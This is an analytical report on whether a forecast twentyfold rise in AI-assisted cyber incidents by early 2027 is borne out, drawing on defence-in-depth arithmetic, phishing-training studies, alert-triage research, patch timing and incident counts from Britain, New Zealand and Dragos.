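If attempts rise twentyfold and the share that become incidents stays the same, incidents rise twentyfold. If that share halves, they rise tenfold. If better attacks make each attempt four times as likely to work, a fivefold rise in attempts is enough to produce twenty times the incidents.

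The share of attempts that succeed also depends on the quality of the extra attempts. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts a year and 100 succeed. They then use AI to send 1.9 million crude emails a year as well, of which one in 100,000 works. This twentyfold rise in attempts increases incidents only from 100 to 119.

### Several layers of defence

Raheja advised companies to put technical controls at several levels, a practice called defence in depth. CISA also stressed this practice in its alert about AI attack programs, according to Geller.

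A hospital might have three layers of defense: an email filter, a login check that requires a phone as well as a password, and software that blocks suspicious programs. If each layer lets through 10% of the attempts that reach it, and the layers fail independently, one in 1,000 attempts gets through all three. If attempts rise twentyfold, the hospital has to cut that to one in 20,000 to keep incidents level. Each layer can then let through only about 3.7%, the cube root of one in 20,000.

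| Share each layer lets through | Attempts that succeed | Incidents after a twentyfold rise in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 1 in 20,000 | Unchanged |
| 5% | 1 in 8,000 | 2.5 times as many |
| 7% | 1 in 2,900 | 7 times as many |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 times as many |
| 12% | 1 in 580 | 35 times as many |

This makes the defenders' task look manageable. The hospital could offset a twentyfold rise in attempted attacks by cutting each layer's failure rate by a factor of 2.7, or by adding a fourth layer that stops 95% of whatever reaches it. But small increases in failure rates also multiply across layers. If AI helps attackers enough to raise each layer's failure rate from 10% to 12%, incidents rise 35-fold instead of twentyfold.

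Real layers do not fail independently, because one weakness can defeat several at once. The head of consulting at Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, summarises its 2025 investigations in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). He describes attackers who steal session cookies and access tokens, the small pieces of data that show a website that someone has already logged in. A thief with the nurse's token does not need her password or her phone, and does not need to email her.

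If 1% of attempts use a route like this that avoids all three layers, about 1.1% of all attempts succeed, eleven times as many as predicted by the calculation that assumes the layers fail independently. Cutting the share of attempts that each layer lets through from 10% to 3.7% would then reduce incidents by only about 9%, so the hospital would do better to find and close the route.

Layers can also depend on the same administrator account. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups systematically attacked backups, the services that manage logins, and the software that runs many virtual servers on one machine. An intruder who controls the login service may be able to switch off the security software and delete the backups. Mandiant therefore recommends keeping backups outside the company's main login system.

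### User awareness

Raheja told companies to keep training their staff, although he also said awareness was becoming less effective. A large trial at a hospital system suggests that the usual training was never very effective.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned staff to five groups. Employees failed a test if they clicked the link in the email. In four groups, those who clicked saw a training page, while those in the control group saw only an error message.

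The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Ho and colleagues put the relative reduction at 9.5% after adjusting for differences such as which emails people received. A layer of defense that lets through 9.5% fewer attempts offsets a rise in attempts of about 10%, while the forecast implies a rise of up to 1,900%.

The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. In the study, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An attacker who uses AI to test many messages and keep the best one could raise the click rate by much more than training lowers it.

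Persistence also helps attackers, since those who can keep trying need only one click. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked on a test email, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. Real attackers would have a harder time, because the hospital had set its filters to let the test emails through.

Employees saw the training only if they clicked. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who started one but didn't finish, which may be partly because careful people are more likely to finish. The trial also found no link between failures and how recently employees had taken the hospital's annual security course.

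*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found that failing a phishing test can make people slightly more likely to fail the next one. The study covered 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one campaign had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap exists because some people are more prone to clicking than others, but Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the training page added between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Training pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect.

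Reporting may be the more valuable habit. In the university's data, employees clicked on 12.5% of the test emails and reported 5.6%. At that reporting rate, an email sent to 1,000 employees would produce about 56 reports, and the first could let the security team delete the remaining copies. Generative AI threatens this advantage because an attacker can now send each employee a different message, and a report about one may not help the team find the others.

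Training against phishing emails also addresses a shrinking share of break-ins. Phishing emails started 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, down from 22% in 2022, according to SecurityWeek. Kutscher attributes the decline to better automatic filtering. Voice phishing, in which the attacker phones the victim, rose to 11%. Filters therefore seem to have pushed some attackers towards phone calls. These used to require a skilled human talker, but AI can now imitate voices.

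### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack, who might attack a system and how. The hospital's security team would map its computers, the people and suppliers who have access to them, and the routes patient records travel. They would ask what an attacker could do at each part of the map. They would then rank the dangers by likelihood and harm, decide which to fix, and repeat the exercise when the system changes.

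The exercise can reveal shared weaknesses that make layers of defense fail together. A team that traces how a ransomware gang could reach the backups might notice that one administrator's password opens both the main servers and the backup store. Giving the backups a separate login would cost little and might protect the hospital better than another email filter.

Ho and colleagues measured failures after training, but researchers don't seem to have measured how many incidents threat modelling prevents. A trial would be difficult because each company would fix different things. The case for threat modelling rests mainly on its logic and on the damage investigators keep finding where nobody had noticed a shared weakness.

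AI reduces the work an attack takes, which makes old threat models unreliable. A small clinic that once ruled out tailored break-ins as too much work for a criminal should now give them higher priority. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) makes the general point that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

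### Behaviour-based detection

Rule-based security software looks for things defenders have seen before, such as a known piece of malware or an internet address that criminals have used. Attackers can avoid it by changing the malware or the address. Kutscher mentions malware that queries a language model while it runs in order to evade detection.

Behaviour-based software instead learns what is normal for each account and machine. The nurse might usually log in from the same ward between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. and open about 30 patient records a day. If her account logs in from abroad at 3 a.m. and copies 4,000 records, the software gives that activity a high score and alerts the security team, even if the intruder has used no malware. Someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert, and a lower one catches more intruders but also flags more legitimate activity, such as logins by nurses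 who have swapped shifts.

False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so he treated the log as 100,000 events, two of them hostile. A detector that catches both intrusions but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless events produces about 100 false alarms a day. Only 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected people to start ignoring them all. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000.

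If software wrongly flagged one in a million of the 3.5 billion events that HPE records each day, analysts would have 3,500 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that is a full day's work for 73 people.

Records from working security centres show the same imbalance. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a centre that received 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022 but recorded only 227 true attacks in the two decades to 2022. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports that analysts spend more than half of their time reviewing false alerts.

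This is the best argument for Raheja's advice to tailor detection to each network. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 people who work with such alarms. They found that most of the false ones were correct matches with an innocent local explanation. For example, a hospital's backup program copies every patient record each night, which looks like theft. A vendor that sells software to thousands of customers can't know about that program, but the hospital's staff can add an exception for it. They have to write the exception narrowly, or an intruder could use it to copy records undetected.

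In Roelofs (2024), a tuned system that combined weak signals from many alerts detected all 592 known attacks at a company with more than 50,000 employees, with only two false positives. The result comes from one company, and no test of this kind can count attacks that everyone missed.

### Why hiring more analysts is not enough

A surge in attacks would make each alarm more likely to be real. If Axelsson's network faced 40 attempted intrusions a day instead of two, the detector would raise 140 alarms instead of 102, an increase of only 37%. Of those alarms, 29% would be real, up from 2%.

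Real intrusions would take up most of the extra time. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alarm and a full working day to investigate and contain an intrusion. The network would then need about four analysts before the surge and 43 after it. Few companies could hire that quickly, which supports Raheja's claim that more staff alone would not be enough. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 79% of security chiefs said their employers expected them to manage AI risks without a matching increase in resources or expertise, according to The Hacker News' *The Sixth Voice of the CISO Data Shows Cyber Risk Has Moved* (2026). Proofpoint sells tools and training for this work, so it has an interest in the finding.

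Staff also can't react fast enough in some cases. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A night shift could have removed the first intruder in those eight hours.

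Automation could take over much of the reading. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents could search the company's logs before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or pass it to a person. The researchers tested five standard ways of organising such an agent, and all of them missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

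The agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong, when they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third judges between them and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly passed about 1.2% of the harmless ones to analysts. Overall, it passed on 18.4% of alerts and cost about 11 cents per alert processed. If it did equally well in a centre that receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, analysts would read about 130 a day and the system would cost about $1,100 a day.

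The test was easier than that result suggests. Two rules about web-server errors had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. Such a filter would be useless on a network where those errors are routine, and the experiment offers little evidence about subtler attacks. The standard agents' failure is more informative, since they missed so many attacks that were easy to tell from normal activity. But the tests used GPT-4.1, which was already an old model by then, and current models may do better.

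Security teams have been cautious about handing over such decisions. A 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, cited in *REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert handling, found that analysts used language models mainly to understand alerts, not to decide what to do about them. *REFINE* argues that the right decision also changes as an organisation's own criteria change.

### The race between patching and exploitation

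Time to exploit measures how long after the release of a patch, an update that fixes a vulnerability, attackers first use the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant estimates it at −7 days for 2025, which means that exploitation began, on average, a week before customers could get the patch.

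A hospital that takes 30 days to install each patch would have been protected a month before the first attack, based on the average timing of first attacks in 2018. Based on the 2025 average, the first attack would come 37 days before the hospital was protected.

The average covers only flaws that attackers used, so it does not mean that they exploit most flaws before a patch exists. A few flaws that spies used secretly for months could also lower it considerably. Patches still protect customers against later attackers. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups used before the patch and three more began using afterwards. A company that installed the patch immediately could still have avoided attacks from those three.

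Generative AI probably explains little of the fall up to 2025. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. But attackers were already exploiting more flaws soon after disclosure. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

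In 2026 AI sharply increased the number of patches. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He added that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in October alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The kernel's developers label many minor bugs as vulnerabilities, so most of the thousand were probably not dangerous, but someone at each company still has to decide which ones are.

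HPE's customers faced the same work that month. *HPE Patches Dozens of Critical Flaws in Networking Products* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the company fixed 72 vulnerabilities in its networking products. Eight had the maximum severity rating and could let attackers run their own code or get past login checks. Companies rely on networking equipment to keep intruders out of the systems behind it, so a flaw there can remove a whole layer of defence. Routers and similar devices usually can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. Kutscher describes malware that stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90.

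Every patch helps customers who install it but endangers those who do not, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, as the AI model did in the Firefox experiment. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that AI could find, and its maker uses AI to find and fix 900. A customer who installs every update still has 100 flaws, which attackers would have to discover without a patch to study. A customer who never updates has all 1,000, and attackers can use the patches to find 900 of them.

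By early November 2026, experts had not seen exploitation rise as much as the number of patches, according to Martin. Criminals may need time to turn the new information into attacks, or defenders may be fixing the flaws most useful to attackers first.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders as AI changes cybersecurity. Defenders control the systems under attack, so they can monitor and alter them and decide what behaviour to allow. The hospital, for instance, can set its patient database to accept connections only from ward computers. An attacker's AI model, however capable, has to work within that rule or find a flaw in it. The agency added that defenders need investment and "disciplined adoption" of AI to get this advantage.

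CISA similarly said that AI attack programs do not change which protections companies need, but make adopting them more urgent. NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) calls security fundamentals the best way to repel many of the mass-produced attacks now in circulation. This fits the known AI-assisted campaigns, in which attackers mostly used weak passwords and old flaws. A stronger password that stops a human intruder from guessing it also stops an AI agent.

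Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is less optimistic about the near future. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's agent can tell at once whether an exploit worked and try again if it did not. A defender's agent has no such clear signal, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder.

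Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an attacker's agent makes an error, the attack usually fails. If the hospital's agent installs a faulty patch or blocks the wrong connection, that mistake alone could shut down the wards' computers. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each such action and answer for it, so defence can't yet run as fast as an automated attack. He recommended starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports about threats.

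Old technology also helps attackers. Horne said organisations had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap" by delaying upgrades and keeping systems that their makers no longer support. Nobody will patch the flaws AI finds in those systems. The NCSC said even hackers linked to governments often used flaws for which a patch had long been available.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different periods. Defenders may well gain more from AI than attackers once they have replaced old systems and learned to automate safely, but that will take years. Attackers can use a new model on the day they get it. Horne described AI as a great opportunity for defence, but in the same speech he warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Raheja's forecast covers only one year, so the attackers' head start affects it more than any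 later advantage for defenders.

The British government is trying to shorten that head start. In Project DROMOS, it used advanced AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Officials planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. A new £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre is to carry out similar searches across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

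The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents for defence. The NCSC will supply the platform and information about threats, while security companies and open-source developers build agents that work inside organisations. The first phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon considers blocking hard to automate safely, since an agent that blocks the wrong connection can cause an outage. He said that AI agents for defence were not ready for organisations to rely on and would take "time, effort, and research", so Cyber Shield is unlikely to lower the conversion rate much before February 2027.

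## What the incident counts since February 2026 show

By early December 2026, no published count of incidents had come close to rising twentyfold. Official totals in Britain and New Zealand ranged from well below the previous year's level to about a third above it, and only one smaller series had more than doubled. But these counts end in August or September, so they miss the autumn, when several agencies reported break-ins involving AI agents.

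The British figures come from the annual review of the UK's NCSC, as reported in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026). *New Zealand cyber incident reports hit two-year high* (Bacudo, 2026) covers the latest quarter from New Zealand's agency, which is also called the NCSC. The totals for ransomware incidents at industrial companies come from Dragos, an American security company, as reported in *Industrial ransomware hits 1,140 incidents in Q2 2026* (Tarre, 2026) and *Australia logs 20 industrial ransomware incidents in Q3* (Lagonsin, 2026).

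As a benchmark, the last column of the table shows the ratio each count would have reached if incidents had stayed level until 11 February 2026 and then grown steadily towards twenty times that level a year later.

| Count | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Ratio | Ratio on a steady path to twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to Britain's NCSC, year to August | 1,727 | 1,831 | 1.06 | 1.9 |
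| Incidents needing the British NCSC's support, year to August | 429 | 337 | 0.79 | 1.9 |
| Nationally significant incidents in Britain, year to August | 204 | 80 | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| Reports to New Zealand's NCSC, April to June | 1,315 | 1,129 | 0.86 | 2.2 |
| Reports to New Zealand's NCSC, July to September | 1,249 | 1,694 | 1.36 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand incidents needing specialist support, July to September* | 77 | 179 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
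| Industrial ransomware incidents worldwide, July to September (Dragos)* | About 1,020 | 1,266 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

*Compared with January to March 2026. All other rows compare the latest period with the same period a year earlier.

### Britain

The British reporting year began in September 2025, so about 45% of it had passed when Raheja's interview appeared. A surge that began in February would look smaller in the annual totals but still be visible. If reports had grown steadily towards twentyfold, the NCSC would have received about 3,200 by the end of August, but it received 1,831.

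The number of nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, from a total that Infosecurity Magazine had called the highest ever. Part of this fall may reflect how NCSC staff grade incidents. They placed 21% of the incidents they supported in the top three categories in the year to August 2024, 48% the next year, and 24% the year after that. The NCSC does not seem to have announced a change to its scale, but its incident team judges each case's severity and potential effect on the country, so staff could have become stricter even if the definitions stayed the same.

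Stricter grading cannot explain the whole fall in nationally significant incidents. If nothing else had changed, the lower categories would have gained the 124 incidents that the top ones lost, but they gained only 32, going from 225 to 257. If staff had graded the same share of the latest 337 incidents as nationally significant as they did the year before, the count would have been about 160, still fewer than the previous 204. The agency took on 18% of the reports it received, down from 25%, so it may also have become more selective about which cases to support.

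In June the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it, a figure that seems hard to reconcile with only 80 nationally significant incidents. He was giving a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Accounts of the lecture differ on the period the figure covers. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives five months. RUSI's own summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, refers to the year to May 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) specifies June 2025 to May 2026.

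The longer period is almost certainly right, because 200 incidents in five months would be a rate of 480 a year, well above the 337 incidents of every kind that the agency supported in the year to August. Someone may have taken "the year to May" to mean January to May. The Computer Weekly headline also attributes all 200 incidents to hostile states, while Horne linked about 75% to them.

Both of the NCSC's figures can be correct because an attack on infrastructure can be minor. The NCSC's scale puts early signs of activity against a large organisation, such as a power company, in category 5, two levels below the threshold for national significance. The periods also differ by three months. If June to August 2025 contributed a quarter of that year's 204 nationally significant incidents, that would add 51 to the 80 from the following year. Even if all 131 had affected infrastructure, at least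 69 of Horne's 200 or more would have been less serious.

RUSI's summary has no total for the previous year, so Horne's figure cannot show whether attacks on infrastructure are increasing. The figure does suggest that states cause much of the NCSC's work.

Constantin reports from the annual review that the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected compromise. Warnings to organisations are a different measure from incidents that needed the agency's help, so it would be meaningless to compare the 8,500 with the previous year's 429 such incidents, even though the ratio is almost exactly twenty to one.

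### New Zealand

New Zealand's agency, NCSC NZ, publishes its counts every quarter, so the months after the interview can be examined separately. The number of reports barely changed for a year and then jumped. The agency received 1,249 reports in the third quarter of 2025, according to *NCSC report for Quarter 3 2025 shows large increase* (2025). NCSC NZ gives totals of 1,131 for the fourth quarter and 1,164 for the first quarter of 2026. *New Zealanders urged to take care* (2026) gives 1,129 for the second quarter. In the third quarter, the agency received 1,694 reports, 50% more than in the second.

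The second quarter's total was 14% below the 1,315 reports given in Scoop's *Scams And Fraud On The Rise, Financial Losses Decline* (2025) for the same months of 2025. There were 2,823 reports in the two full quarters since the interview, only 10% more than a year earlier.

Phishing and fraud drove the latest jump, according to Bacudo, so the jump doesn't necessarily mean that many more outsiders broke into computer systems. The total also includes cases that the agency passes to others. NCSC NZ's *Incidents and referrals* shows that the agency responded directly to 632 of the second quarter's 1,129 incidents, and referred 364 to the police and 98 to a telecoms industry body. The quarterly total of 1,694 was the highest in two years, but not the highest ever.

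NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) also describes a significant increase in financial losses. People and organisations reported losing NZ$5.9 million in the third quarter, more than twice the NZ$2.7 million reported in the second. But this was less than half the NZ$12.4 million reported in the same quarter of 2025, when a few very large thefts inflated the total.

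The more serious incidents better support Raheja's warning. In the first quarter of 2026 the agency dealt with three "highly significant" incidents, its first in that category since the 2021/22 financial year. The intruders reached sensitive data about thousands of people. The agency's chief operating officer, Mike Jagusch, said basic measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) could have helped defend against the incidents (NCSC NZ, *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, 2026). Some of them may have begun before 11 February, midway through the quarter. A rise from zero also can't be expressed as a multiple, so it gives little indication of whether incidents are heading for a twentyfold increase.

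The agency gives specialist technical support when an incident might matter nationally. It did so 90 times in the fourth quarter of 2025, 77 times in the first quarter of 2026, 92 in the second and 179 in the third. The last increase was 1.9-fold, close to the 2.1-fold growth per quarter needed for the forecast twentyfold rise in a year.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain that increase if the incidents were independent. A quarterly count of about 92 typically varies at random by around 10 in either direction, and the count rose by 87. But one break-in at a supplier can put dozens of its customers at risk, so a few large attacks could have produced most of the increase.

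### Ransomware

Dragos counted 1,140 ransomware incidents at industrial companies worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, up 12%, according to Tarre. If that increase was measured from the first quarter, the first quarter had about 1,020. Lagonsin gives 1,266 for the third quarter, 11% more than the second. At 11% a quarter, incidents would take about seven years to multiply by twenty.

Growth in Australia and New Zealand was similar. Dragos recorded 19 incidents across the two countries in each of the first two quarters and 23 in the third, 20 of them in Australia. A twentyfold rise from 19 would mean 380 industrial victims in a quarter, or about four a day.

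These totals cover only one part of the economy. Researchers who count ransomware across all sectors usually rely on leak sites, which are incomplete and a poor guide to when attacks took place. A gang that breaks into a factory in March might negotiate through April and name the company only in May, after talks fail. It might also publish several months' victims on one day to attract attention. A record quarter on leak sites can therefore include many break-ins from the quarter before, and a November surge in break-ins might not appear there until the new year.

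If cheaper attacks lead gangs to attack poorer victims, as the economics suggest, leak sites could also list a smaller share of victims. A gang that breaks into 400 networks but has time to negotiate with only 20 victims has little reason to publish data from all the others. Leak-site totals would then rise more slowly than break-ins.

### Demand for incident response

Companies that investigate and clean up after attacks see many incidents before they appear in official counts. In December, Kobie reported that such firms were turning away potential clients, and the Reuters report in Claims Journal linked the shortage of responders to AI-powered attacks. This is the best available sign that incidents increased after September.

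News that firms are refusing clients is a poor measure of how much requests have increased, because a fairly small increase is enough to overload a firm that was already nearly full. Suppose a firm can handle 100 cases a month and usually gets 90. If requests rise by a third, it gets 120 and has to refuse 20. If they rise twentyfold, it gets 1,800 and has to refuse 1,700.

Requests can also rise faster than incidents. A hospital that can't get help from one firm will call others, and if it calls five, all five record a request for one attack. Counting completed investigations avoids this problem, but that number stops rising when investigators have no time for more cases.

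### Delays in detecting and publishing incidents

Official counts appear well after the periods they cover. The British agency published its review on 3 November, 64 days after the end of the year it covers. New Zealand's last three quarterly reports came out between 51 and 83 days after the end of the quarter. The newest figures cover only the first 232 days of the forecast year, up to 30 September.

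The missing months matter because attackers' tools improved quickly in 2026. GLM-5.3 came out only in August, and the campaign against Check Point servers began in October. If criminals needed a few months to learn to use the new tools, most of the resulting incidents would have happened after the official counts end.

Victims also take time to discover intrusions, so counts lag further behind. If incidents were growing steadily towards twentyfold and organisations discovered every intrusion exactly two months after it began, they would discover about 40% fewer intrusions each month than began that month.

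A delay like this can hide part of a surge, but the average delay between the start of an incident and its report would have to be nearly five months to reconcile New Zealand's overall figures with steady growth towards twentyfold. The agency received 1.5 times as many reports in the third quarter as in the first. Some intrusions do stay hidden for five months, but most people who lose money to a scam or receive a phishing email notice much sooner.

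The figures for specialist support are easier to reconcile with the forecast. A delay of just under three months would match the rise from 77 to 179 between the first and third quarters, and would put the second quarter at about 89 incidents, close to the 92 that the agency recorded. This is weak evidence, because the delay was chosen to fit the third quarter, and almost any flat series followed by a sudden jump would fit about as well. Later figures will be a better test. If growth is on this path, the agency should give specialist support about 380 times in the last quarter of 2026 and about 800 times in the first quarter of 2027. A return to 100 or 150 would suggest that the third quarter was just a bad one.

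Low reporting rates may also keep smaller cases out of New Zealand's formal data, as Insurance Business' *New data shows fewer New Zealanders harmed by cyber incidents* points out. But the third quarter's jump doesn't suggest that people have become less willing to report since February.

### What official forecasters expect

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. According to Martin, the alliance wrote in its alert, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Like Raheja, it expected change to come quickly. But the quoted warning is about what attackers and defenders will be able to do, and it could prove correct without any rise in incidents if both sides improved equally.

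Horne's November warning of an "unprecedented rise" was closer to Raheja's because it concerned the number of incidents. In *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Woollacott (2026) quotes him as adding that AI had not invented new ways to attack. In his view, the danger was that attackers could now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long.

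"Unprecedented" is a much weaker claim than "twentyfold". Britain's nationally significant incidents rose 2.3-fold in the year to August 2025, to 204. If they had not grown faster in any earlier year, a rise from the latest total of 80 to 185 would be a new record for growth in a single year, even though 185 is below 204. Twentyfold growth would bring the total to 1,600.

Discoveries of serious vulnerabilities did rise, reaching 3.6 times their 2025 level in May, according to figures that Epoch AI reviewed. Experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation when Horne spoke, so he was forecasting incidents from the number of vulnerabilities being found. That number can grow much faster than the number of break-ins if customers install the patches.

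The NCSC's longer-term forecasts are more precise. It says attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence assessments generally use that phrase for a chance of about 80–90%, so the forecast gives a probability, an event and a date, which Raheja either omitted or left unclear. However, a single attack would fulfil the forecast, regardless of the total number of incidents.

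The agency also expects China, Russia and other states to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028. Woollacott reports that the organisations that run infrastructure are adopting AI too, which gives attackers more systems to target. This could increase incidents even if the cost of an attack stopped falling. In New Zealand, NCSC NZ's *Cyber Threat Report 2026* (2026) urged leaders to prepare for threats that AI is transforming.

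These agencies broadly agree with Raheja on the direction of change, but none of the warnings quoted here includes a figure for the growth in incidents. The British agency's most specific predictions are for 2028, not February 2027.

### What the last weeks would have to bring

On 5 December 2026, 67 days of the forecast year remained. How much the number of incidents must still grow for the forecast to come true depends on how many have occurred since the autumn, a period the public counts do not yet cover, and on how the forecast is read. It could mean that the rate of incidents in February 2027 must be twenty times the rate a year earlier or, more strictly, that the total for the whole forecast year must be twenty times the previous year's total.

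The table shows both for several possible levels of incidents so far. For simplicity, the calculations assume that incidents were steady over the year before the interview and have run at a constant level since.

| Level of incidents since 11 February 2026, compared with the year before | Further growth needed for a twentyfold rate | Doubling time needed | Average level needed over the last 67 days for a twentyfold annual total |
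|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20-fold | 16 days | 105 times |
| 1.5 times | 13-fold | 18 days | 102 times |
| Twice | 10-fold | 20 days | 100 times |
| 5 times | 4-fold | 34 days | 87 times |

The first reading would require incidents to double every two to five weeks until the middle of February. The second reading is almost impossible for any broad count, because so much of the forecast year has passed. Even if incidents had been at five times their earlier level since February, they would have to average 87 times the earlier level for the rest of the year.

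New Zealand's agency received 4,859 reports between April 2025 and March 2026, the four quarters closest to the year before the interview. A twentyfold increase would mean 97,180 reports over the next four quarters. The agency received 2,823 in the first two, so there would have to be more than 94,000 in the last two, or about 520 a day. In the third quarter of 2026, it received about 18 a day.

Some measures could still jump suddenly. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. A similar outbreak, perhaps using a flaw that AI had found, could push the number of infected machines far above twenty times its usual level for a week. A count that treats the outbreak as one incident would rise much less, and a brief spike would not show that cheaper attacks had permanently raised the number of victims.

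The forecast looks less extreme if it is read as starting from February 2025, because it then requires only fourfold growth in the forecast year, which means doubling by mid-August. New Zealand's specialist-support cases slightly more than doubled. Its overall reports and the Dragos ransomware count did not double, and they would have to grow about threefold in the following six months to reach fourfold growth for the year.

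If New Zealand's agency keeps to its recent timetable, it will publish its figures for January to March 2027 between late May and late June. The British review that covers February 2027 is unlikely to appear before the autumn.
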